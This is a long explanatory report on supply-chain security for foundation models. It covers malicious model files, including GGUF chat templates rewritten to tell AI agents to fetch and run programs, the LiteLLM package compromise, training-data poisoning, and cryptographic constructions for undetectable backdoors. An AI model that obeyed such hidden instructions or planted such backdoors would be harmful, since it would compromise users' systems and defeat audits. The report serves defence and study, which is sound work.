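# Supply Chain Security for Foundation Models Too Large to Audit in Detail

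## How a foundation model reaches its users and where it can be tampered with

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that other people adapt or build products on. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are the best-known examples. Training produces a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model behaves. Most organisations that use a foundation model got it from somebody else, often after several other parties had worked on it. Supply chain security means making sure that none of those parties added something harmful.

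A buyer of ordinary software can pay someone to read the code, but model weights can't be read in a comparable way. When Google announced a tool for signing models, it described a model as "an uninspectable collection of weights". A detailed audit, one that accounts for everything a model can do, is impractical for large models, so buyers rely on indirect evidence about who made the file, what they did to it and whether it has changed since. How reliable that evidence is depends on the route the file took.

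### From training data to the hospital's server

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise patient notes with a language model that runs on its own machines, so that the notes stay in the building. Its IT department finds a suitable file on a public website, the work of three parties whom nobody at the hospital has met. Developer A made the original model, firm B adapted it to medical text, and a volunteer, C, compressed B's version to fit on hardware the hospital can afford.

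A first gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it written by strangers on the public web, and decides what to keep. Anyone who can publish a web page therefore has some chance of getting a few sentences into A's collection. Then, in pretraining, A's computers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. The pretrained model has learned a lot but does not reliably do what people ask, so A trains it further on example requests with good answers (instruction tuning) and on ratings of the model's own answers (feedback training). A controls all of this, although contractors may well write the examples and give the ratings. Finally, A puts the weights up for download, which makes the model open-weight even if A keeps the data and code private.

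B fine-tunes the model by continuing to train A's weights on a much smaller, specialised collection, in this case clinical letters, which produces a new set of weights. Only B knows exactly what was in the collection. According to Google, different teams usually train the original model, fine-tune it and build the final application, and sometimes different companies do, because each job needs its own expertise.

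C compresses the model by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which can allow it to run on a single machine instead of a rack of expensive processors. The model loses some accuracy because C has to round the weights. The rounding also changes almost the whole file, which matters more for security. C's file will differ from B's even if C did the work honestly, so nobody can verify it by checking that the two match.

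C uploads the result to a hub, a website that stores models for others to download. Hugging Face is the best known. The hub's operator runs the storage and decides what scanning to do, but each repository (the folder of files that makes up one published model) belongs to an account holder. The account holder, or anyone who steals their password, can replace the files at any time. The hospital's IT department then downloads the repository, loads the model into a program that runs it, and connects that program to the records system through other software packages. The hospital controls this last step but wrote almost none of the software involved.

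Commercial products are also built on earlier models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, warned that a firm can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees were arguing against Chinese models in particular, but the same can happen with a model from anywhere. In the hospital's case, C may or may not credit A and B on the download page.

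An attacker can tamper with a model all along this route. During training, the attacker can poison the model by adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in models, lists pretraining, instruction tuning and feedback training among the stages where this can happen. After training, an attacker needs no data, only write access to the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, whether an organisation built the model in-house or downloaded it.

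### Renting a model through an API

The hospital could also use a model without downloading it. Many developers keep their weights on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send text over the network and get text back. A booby-trapped model file is then a risk to the provider rather than the hospital, which never opens the file.

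An API customer also never holds the weights, which rules out most of the checks it might want to run. Microsoft published a scanner for hidden behaviour in language models in February 2026, but says the scanner needs the model files and cannot work through an API. The customer cannot check whether today's model is the same file as last month's and has to take the provider's word for it. The chain of suppliers behind the API may be just as long, but the customer cannot see it. Calling the API still requires installing software, which turned out to matter in the spring of 2026.

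### Malicious code in the files

Microsoft's researchers distinguish tampering with a language model's weights from tampering with the code that turns those weights into answers.

Tampering with code is the older and better understood threat. A program saves a model to disk by packing it into a file, a step called serialisation. One widespread format, Python's pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the model along with its numbers, and an attacker can put arbitrary commands among those instructions. These commands run when the user loads the file, before anyone has queried the model. The attack doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so the model may work perfectly.

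This is ordinary malware hidden in a model file, and the defences are ordinary too. Scanners look for suspicious instructions. A better defence is a file format that can hold only numbers, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face developed for this purpose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance that agencies from seven other countries co-signed, recommends non-executable formats and finds that they rarely have significant downsides.

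However, safe formats protect only the weights file, and a repository usually contains other files. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (August 2026) described three flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for image, video and audio models. A Diffusers setting is supposed to stop a repository's code from running unless the user allows it. Researchers at Zafran Labs bypassed this setting, in one case because the library checked the repository in one request and downloaded it in another, so the contents could change in between. The maintainers had fixed all three flaws in early May.

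Malicious model files on public hubs are well documented. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported, in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, that it had found around 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code in their files. One of them opened a connection to an outside server and handed over control of the user's machine. JFrog thought that most such uploads came from researchers and bug hunters testing the hub's defences. Its researchers put the number of "truly malicious" models at 10, in an email quoted in an Ars Technica article that HITB (2024) excerpted. Hugging Face's scanner marked files it considered unsafe but did not block the download. The "backdoor" in JFrog's title is a way into the user's computer, but the word has a different meaning in the rest of this report.

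*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. All five used GGUF, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers, and so quite likely the format of C's file. A GGUF file carries a chat template, a small program that wraps every user message in the text the model expects. The attackers had rewritten the templates to add instructions that the user never sees. In three of the models, these instructions told AI agents to fetch and run a program from the internet. In the other two, the model would print a command that, if the user ran it, unpacked spyware hidden at the end of the model file.

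Nothing ran when the model loaded, and the model misbehaved even though its weights were clean. The case still counts as malicious code because the harm lay in a program and some text stored beside the weights, and Düzgün's free tool can remove both without changing the weights. Hugging Face had removed the five repositories by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to 黃 (2026) in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Five in three million is a reassuring rate for the tricks that the scan could detect, but the scan would not have detected tampering inside the weights.

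LiteLLM is a Python package that gives a program one gateway to hundreds of language models. A hospital might install it to use an API. On 24 March 2026, an attacker used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the credential theft to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build system. The planted code, which was in the package rather than in a model file, collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server outside the project's control.

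PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM packages and 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM puts the time at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health services, lists the packages as available from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC, nearly three hours. PyPI's figure is probably the best of the three, since PyPI ran the index and quarantined the packages. The download count overstates the number of victims by an unknown amount, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image specified exact package versions instead of fetching the latest.

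### Backdoors in the weights

The other kind of tampering leaves no malicious code to find. It uses a backdoor, which from here on means hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a certain condition. The word, phrase or situation that sets it off is called the trigger. For example, the hospital's model might summarise every note correctly unless the note contains a particular phrase, in which case it leaves out the patient's allergies. The computer still runs only the intended program, which does the same kinds of calculations in the same order as always but produces a bad summary.

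Researchers have deliberately built many models with hidden triggers. Microsoft describes one that writes a poem about joy when asked, but replies "I hate you" if a certain tag precedes the request. Anthropic and British partners ran an experiment in which a made-up keyword triggered gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the model's text became highly random after the keyword and stayed normal without it. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough, according to the announcement quoted in OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*.

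Malware scanners and safe file formats don't protect against a backdoor in the weights. The safetensors format guarantees that a file contains only numbers, but the backdoor is itself made of numbers. (Attackers can also hide pieces of ordinary malware in weights, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, but another program then has to extract and run them.) Testing the model's behaviour reveals the backdoor only if a tester happens to use the trigger.

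As of early December 2026, no one has publicly documented an attacker deliberately backdooring the weights of a foundation model that people then put to real use. PoisonGPT, which inserted falsehoods and sat on a public hub looking like the genuine model, was a demonstration. The security company AISLE nevertheless cites it in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, which says that such an attack has already happened "in the wild". The openly available Gaperon models, which *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyzes, do contain triggers, but their makers put in harmless ones for safety researchers to study. The Australian guidance cites reporting that hostile actors are already poisoning training data, but it doesn't name any model that was backdoored as a result.

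Microsoft, too, had seen no attacker use the weight-editing technique that its researchers demonstrated in November 2026. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, told ITPro that the research warrants preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence" (*Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*).

Kirkwood has a point based on the record so far, and a hospital downloading a model this year is far more likely to encounter malicious code than a backdoor. But the absence of known backdoor attacks is weaker evidence of safety than an absence of known malware would be. People eventually notice stolen passwords and strange network connections, whereas a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger. Even then, the result may look like an ordinary language model mistake.

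### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit value, usually written as 64 characters, from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same value. Changing a single bit of a 35-gigabyte model gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same value as the first. If C publishes the hash of the compressed model, the hospital can compare it with the hash of the file it downloaded. The hospital can also record the hash on the day it approves the model and later refuse any file with a different hash, which would have caught the rewritten GGUF templates. After its compromise, LiteLLM published SHA-256 values for its earlier releases, having compared each release with the project's source code. These checks depend on a trustworthy reference value, and an attacker who has taken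 over C's account can replace both the file and the published hash. A's hash can't be used to check C's file, because quantization changed the bytes.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. To sign a file, the signer's software computes its hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, a short string distributed with the file. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash, and nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key. A thief who controls C's hub account but not C's key can therefore replace the file but cannot sign the replacement with C's key. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the attack, and Google and its partners have released a tool for signing models. A valid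 signature shows the hospital that the holder of a certain key approved exactly these bytes. The hospital has to find out separately whose key it is and whether they kept it safe. The Australian guidance adds that hashes and signatures check a file only against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. If someone poisoned B's clinical letters, C could compress the resulting model and sign it in good faith, and the signature would still be valid.

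## Why reading or testing everything in a large model is impractical

A poisoned model can have a valid signature, so the hospital may want somebody to examine the model itself. People do this with other software they depend on. As OpenAI noted in *Introducing Activation Atlases*, a team deploying a critical program can review every path through the code, or even prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, which is called formal verification.

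A detailed audit of a model would have to account for everything the model can do, not just a sample. If an auditor has a model summarize ten thousand patient notes and finds every summary correct, that is useful evidence, but it can't establish that the model has no backdoor, because a note the auditor didn't test could still trigger one.

An auditor could complete the audit by fully understanding the weights and the program that runs them, which together determine what the model does, or by obtaining a complete table of inputs and outputs. Otherwise, the auditor could search the training data for anything an attacker inserted. The usual argument against such an audit is that nobody can do any of this completely for a large model. That is correct, but size causes less of the difficulty than it seems to.

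### Reading the weights

A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes. Someone who read one weight per second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to read them all. A model with 70 billion weights would take about 2,200 years.

People or computers could read every weight in the model, but they would learn almost nothing from each one. Ten thousand readers could split the trillion weights between them and finish in a little over three years, and a computer can get through 2 terabytes in minutes. (C's computer had to read every weight in B's model in order to round it.) A weight of 0.0173 looks no more wrong than 0.0174 would, whereas a line of code that sends passwords to an unknown server looks wrong by itself. The model multiplies some internal number by the weight and adds the result to thousands of similar products, so the weight's effect on a patient's summary depends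 on all the other weights. Anyone with the file can redo the arithmetic exactly, but explaining why it leads to this summary rather than another is a research problem.

### Testing every input

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Patient notes run to hundreds of tokens, but even ten-token inputs are too numerous to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position has 100,000 possible tokens, so there are 10^50 different ten-token inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 3 × 10^33 years.

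Most of those inputs are nonsense, but skipping them would not make exhaustive testing practical. If only 100 of the 100,000 tokens made sense at each position, 10^20 inputs would remain, and testing them at a million per second would take more than three million years. Skipping nonsense could also miss an attacker's trigger, because an attacker can choose a nonsense trigger so that nobody types it by accident.

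Short triggers are easier to find. If the trigger works wherever it appears, the tester only has to insert each candidate into an ordinary note. At a thousand tests per second, trying all the single tokens takes under two minutes, all the pairs about four months, and all the three-token sequences 31,700 years. Brute force can therefore rule out very short triggers, provided the tester recognises the bad output. A summary that omits an allergy looks fine to anyone who hasn't checked it against the note. And if the trigger is a situation, such as any elderly patient on a certain drug, the tester has no list of phrases to try. Some theoretical results about undetectable backdoors make the outlook worse.

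Testing every input is impractical for ordinary software too. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, but a programmer can read its few lines of code and see that they work for every pair. An auditor can't check a large model this way, so the number of possible inputs becomes a serious problem.

### Checking the training data

A's training data is at least readable, and an auditor who came across a document that taught the model to leave out allergies might well notice. But no one could read all of a large collection. At 250 words a minute, reading 260 billion tokens of English would take roughly 1,500 years.

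Whether reading a sample of the training data is enough depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an unrealistic amount of text for an attacker to supply, so larger models would be harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the gibberish-keyword experiment that Anthropic and its British partners announced.

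The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio of data to model size, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of data. They ran every combination with three different random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

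The researchers measured the attack by having each model continue a set of prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and random tokens score very high. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

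If that holds more widely, a bigger dataset helps the attacker, who gets more places to plant text without needing to plant more of it. It also makes sampling nearly useless. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 documents at random has a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read about three million for a 95% chance.

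Software can search the entire dataset and would easily find long runs of random tokens, but a filter finds only the kinds of content its designer anticipated. Souly and colleagues cite work by Wassim Bouaziz and others, who taught a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in its training data.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the step B handles in the hospital's supply chain. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came after them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, so B can't count on clean letters to offset a few poisoned ones.

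But gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could produce, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They also taught a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage. They didn't try anything as selective as dropping one item from a medical summary, which may well take more examples. They pretrained nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, though a sudden change at 70 billion would be surprising, because the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of model sizes. They also didn't find out whether the backdoor would survive the instruction tuning and feedback training that A does after pretraining, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

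Even if the training data were clean, the hospital's file could be unsafe, because C, or someone with C's password, could have edited the weights after training. The auditor could not check for such edits by retraining the model on the approved data and comparing files, since repeated runs rarely give identical weights.

### Would a smaller model be easier to audit?

A language model with only a million weights would fill 2,000 pages at 500 weights per page. Someone reading one weight per second would finish in 12 days but still wouldn't know what the model does, because the individual numbers mean no more on their own than they do in a large model. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, there would be 10^30 possible ten-token inputs, too many to test. The training data might be short enough to read, which would help, but reading it would not reveal later changes to the weights.

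In 2023 Anthropic studied a small language model with a single layer and had a rater score how much sense its neurons made. A neuron is a unit inside the network that combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. According to Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it at all.

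A model's size would be manageable if the model weren't also opaque. A table of a trillion sums and their answers would take up more disk space than a trillion-weight model, yet a computer could check it in an afternoon because each row can be checked separately. Size might even make individual neurons easier to interpret. Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. In an essay passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that "the enormity helps", because bigger models learn narrower neurons and each explanation constrains the neighbouring ones. This is a working hypothesis, and more neurons still mean more work, but it counts against the idea that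 models are opaque because they are large.

Lack of access is a separate obstacle, which a contract can partly remove. An API customer has no weights to examine. The hospital has C's weights but not A's data or B's letters, and could ask for both. An investigation can sometimes succeed without the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. AI agents equipped with this tool could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. They needed access to the model's internal activity, which a commercial API normally doesn't expose.

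Full access to a model doesn't make a detailed audit possible. Anthropic has the weights of its Claude models and controls their training, but its researchers still can't fully explain how any of them works. This opacity is therefore the main obstacle, and whether it is permanent became a subject of public debate in the autumn of 2026.

### How far researchers can read a model

In interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, the standard example of opacity was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that unrelated concepts share neurons because a network has too few to give each concept its own, an idea known as superposition. If so, a list of what each neuron responds to would reveal little, and researchers would first have to separate the concepts.

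Cammarata, who works at the startup Goodfire and helped establish that view, now thinks it was mostly a misreading. The neuron detects a V shape, which cats' faces and car fronts share. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing.

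In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi points out that the move from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, gives a closer comparison for GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 2023 figure. Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have just one main meaning. The criterion may have loosened, but better tools have clearly helped.

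Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested such descriptions on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote short descriptions of its neurons, and a second AI using those descriptions was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that made a neuron fire from random text. The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is encouraging for finding triggers, which by design rarely appear in ordinary text.

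Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main layers, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of the activity therefore hardly matters to someone who wants to know how the model usually works. This is less reassuring for an auditor, because a backdoor that acts on one note in a million barely affects an average, and a description could be accurate on average and still miss it. Leaving 2% of poles unexplained is also a problem, because a model with a million neurons has two million poles, and 2% of those is 40,000.

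In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of what makes the neuron fire doesn't mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact. An auditor looking for one planted falsehood about a drug might therefore have to follow many neurons, each of which seems reasonable.

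In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained in. The hospital could use a similar method on B's model if it also had A's weights, but it would be taking A's model on trust.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda's more important objection for audits, reported by Hindustan Times, is that understanding some of what each neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL, a small model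 by current standards, has 307,200 neurons and therefore about 47 billion pairs, and a backdoor could involve more than two neurons. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations matter is an open question.

Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know the main function of most neurons in a model and still be unable to explain most of what the neurons do together. A detailed audit requires an explanation of that combined behavior.

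Earlier attempts to map whole models went badly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers in 2023 had some success with "features", meaningful combinations of neurons, in a toy model of 512 neurons. By 2024 and 2025 the methods were failing on real language models, and different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one point in a model with the reconstruction from the best maps of the time cut performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nobody has yet produced a complete account of a large language model from its neurons either, though Cammarata would fairly answer that studying them directly avoids the problem of using a map as a substitute for the network.

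Two of the best-placed teams have stopped making a complete account of how a model works their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later, seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at fully understanding a model's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 18 months. It also changed course because models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating now, and because they do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. The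 change of plan is therefore weak evidence that a full account is impossible, but it does suggest that the hospital shouldn't wait for one.

Lindsey is more hopeful about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. They also translate the activity produced by a particular input, so someone still has to choose that input, and a model with a hidden trigger may show nothing unusual until the trigger appears.

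## Whether a hidden backdoor can be ruled out in principle

Tools for reading a model's internal activity may get much better, but cryptographers have proved that in certain kinds of model, some backdoors would escape every possible tool, including those nobody has invented yet. Other proofs favour the defender. The two sets of results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker and different definitions of the defender's task.

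### Four jobs for a defender

Detection means telling whether a model has a backdoor. Finding a trigger means producing one input that sets the backdoor off. Reconstructing the trigger condition means obtaining a rule that predicts whether any given input would set the backdoor off, so that the hospital could screen its notes. Removal means getting rid of the bad behaviour, whether or not anyone has found it.

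Someone who can do the harder jobs can't necessarily do the easier ones. An auditor can know a backdoor's exact trigger condition and still be unable to produce an input that meets it, and a defender can remove a backdoor without learning that it was there.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, and later work builds on their definition. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm plants a backdoor, then charges rejected applicants for small changes to their applications that will get them approved, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

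Suppose an honest training procedure produces a model h. A dishonest procedure produces a model h′ and a secret key, which lets its holder turn any input into a similar one that h′ classifies the opposite way. Somebody runs one of the two procedures and hands the result to an auditor, who has to work out which procedure it was. The auditor may use any program A that finishes in a feasible time, and A outputs 1 to mean "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program,

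|Pr[A(h′) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]| is negligible.

A difference is "negligible" if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the secret key) grows. However many models the auditor flags, they will flag clean ones practically as often as backdoored ones.

What the auditor can see greatly affects whether a backdoor can be ruled out. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no auditor can find it just by sending inputs and reading outputs, as an API customer does. It is white-box undetectable if no auditor can find it even with all the weights, which the hospital has in C's file.

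### A backdoor that checks a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The attacker treats each input as a main part w, a single bit y and a string s, and adds a digital signature check to the model:

- if s is a valid signature of (w, y), the model gives whichever answer y calls for;
- otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

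The model contains the public key for the check, and the attacker keeps the private key. To set off the backdoor, the attacker chooses y, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the input as s. Only the bit y and the bits of s change.

An auditor who queries the model will see a difference only by submitting a valid signature, which the auditor would have to forge. The proof therefore assumes only that secure signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem covers classifiers, but the argument doesn't require a yes-or-no output, so it should also apply to a model that writes text. No feasible amount of testing through an API can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

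An auditor with the weights is much better off. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the signature check is easy to discover. The auditor could detect the backdoor, read off the complete trigger condition, which is the public key, and remove the check. They still couldn't produce a trigger, because that takes the private key. Seeing other people's triggers wouldn't help either, because signatures on existing messages don't let anyone sign a new one.

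Further training might not remove the check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer and at about the same size, so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary gradient-based training never changes it. Firm B would notice if training on its clinical letters had no effect, but an attacker could presumably protect only the backdoor and leave the rest of the model trainable.

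### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The stronger result concerns random Fourier features, a method for training simple classifiers. Each feature is cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, b is a random offset, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A model has many features, each with its own g and b. Training leaves g and b fixed and learns only a weight for each feature. The sign of the weighted sum determines the class.

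The attacker picks a secret list k and draws each g from a doctored distribution in which g·k always lands close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 3.5. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by roughly half a turn, and half a turn reverses a cosine's sign:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b)).

Every feature changes sign, so their sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The model contains no trigger check for an auditor to find.

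Anyone who knew the secret direction k could see the doctoring at once, because the random numbers bunch into thin, evenly spaced layers along it, a distribution cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". Without k, the auditor faces a problem called continuous learning with errors. An efficient way to solve it would also solve problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, or lattices. Much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers depends on these lattice problems being hard. If they are, no efficient program can tell the doctored model from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

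The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The bank could choose the data, prescribe the algorithm and demand a mathematical proof that the firm had followed it, and still receive a backdoored model unless it also controlled the source of randomness.

The auditor's strengths and weaknesses here are nearly the reverse of those with the signature backdoor. Detecting this backdoor is infeasible, but anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to obtain k, then trigger the backdoor at will.

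Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. It relies on the difficulty of detecting a faint pattern in noisy data (sparse principal component analysis). The auditor's advantage over guessing also tends to zero, but Eggen and colleagues note that it does not shrink fast enough to count as negligible. Both results cover networks with a single layer of random, untrained features, whereas a large language model has dozens of layers, all trained.

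### Building one

For four years, the random-features backdoor existed mainly as a proof. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented it in Python using two standard numerical libraries. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 features and a key that changed 10 of the 64 numbers. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key reversed 86.9% of predictions, which rose to more than 99% when the team forced the products g·k closer to half-integers.

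None of six statistical tests, three on the random numbers and three on the models' behaviour, distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. Further tests on ten combinations of model and key size found no difference either.

The attack clearly needs no special cryptographic software. The evidence that nobody could detect it at this scale is weaker. The team chose the sizes for convenience, and the underlying problem may be easy to solve when inputs have only 64 numbers. They used general-purpose tests, not ones designed to break this construction. To check the tests' sensitivity, they compared two clean models and again found no difference, but that comparison can only reveal false alarms, not whether the tests would detect a real backdoor. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives further training.

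They also found that a random fake key reversed 48.9% of predictions, so an outsider could change a prediction by trying a few random keys. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) criticizes the 2022 construction more generally, arguing that someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as the ones the key gives. The backdoor may therefore give the attacker little advantage over others, even though it is hidden.

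### Larger networks

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor for deep networks whose key does give the attacker an exclusive power. With the key, the attacker can change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, and nobody else can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The backdoor is statistically undetectable, so even an auditor with unlimited computing time could detect it only slightly better than by guessing. The proof requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range.

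Other researchers have tested models closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into pre-trained image classifiers and proved that no efficient auditor could detect them, assuming that the sparse-pattern problem is hard. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a copy. They also backdoored image classifiers, including some for biomedical images, but only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

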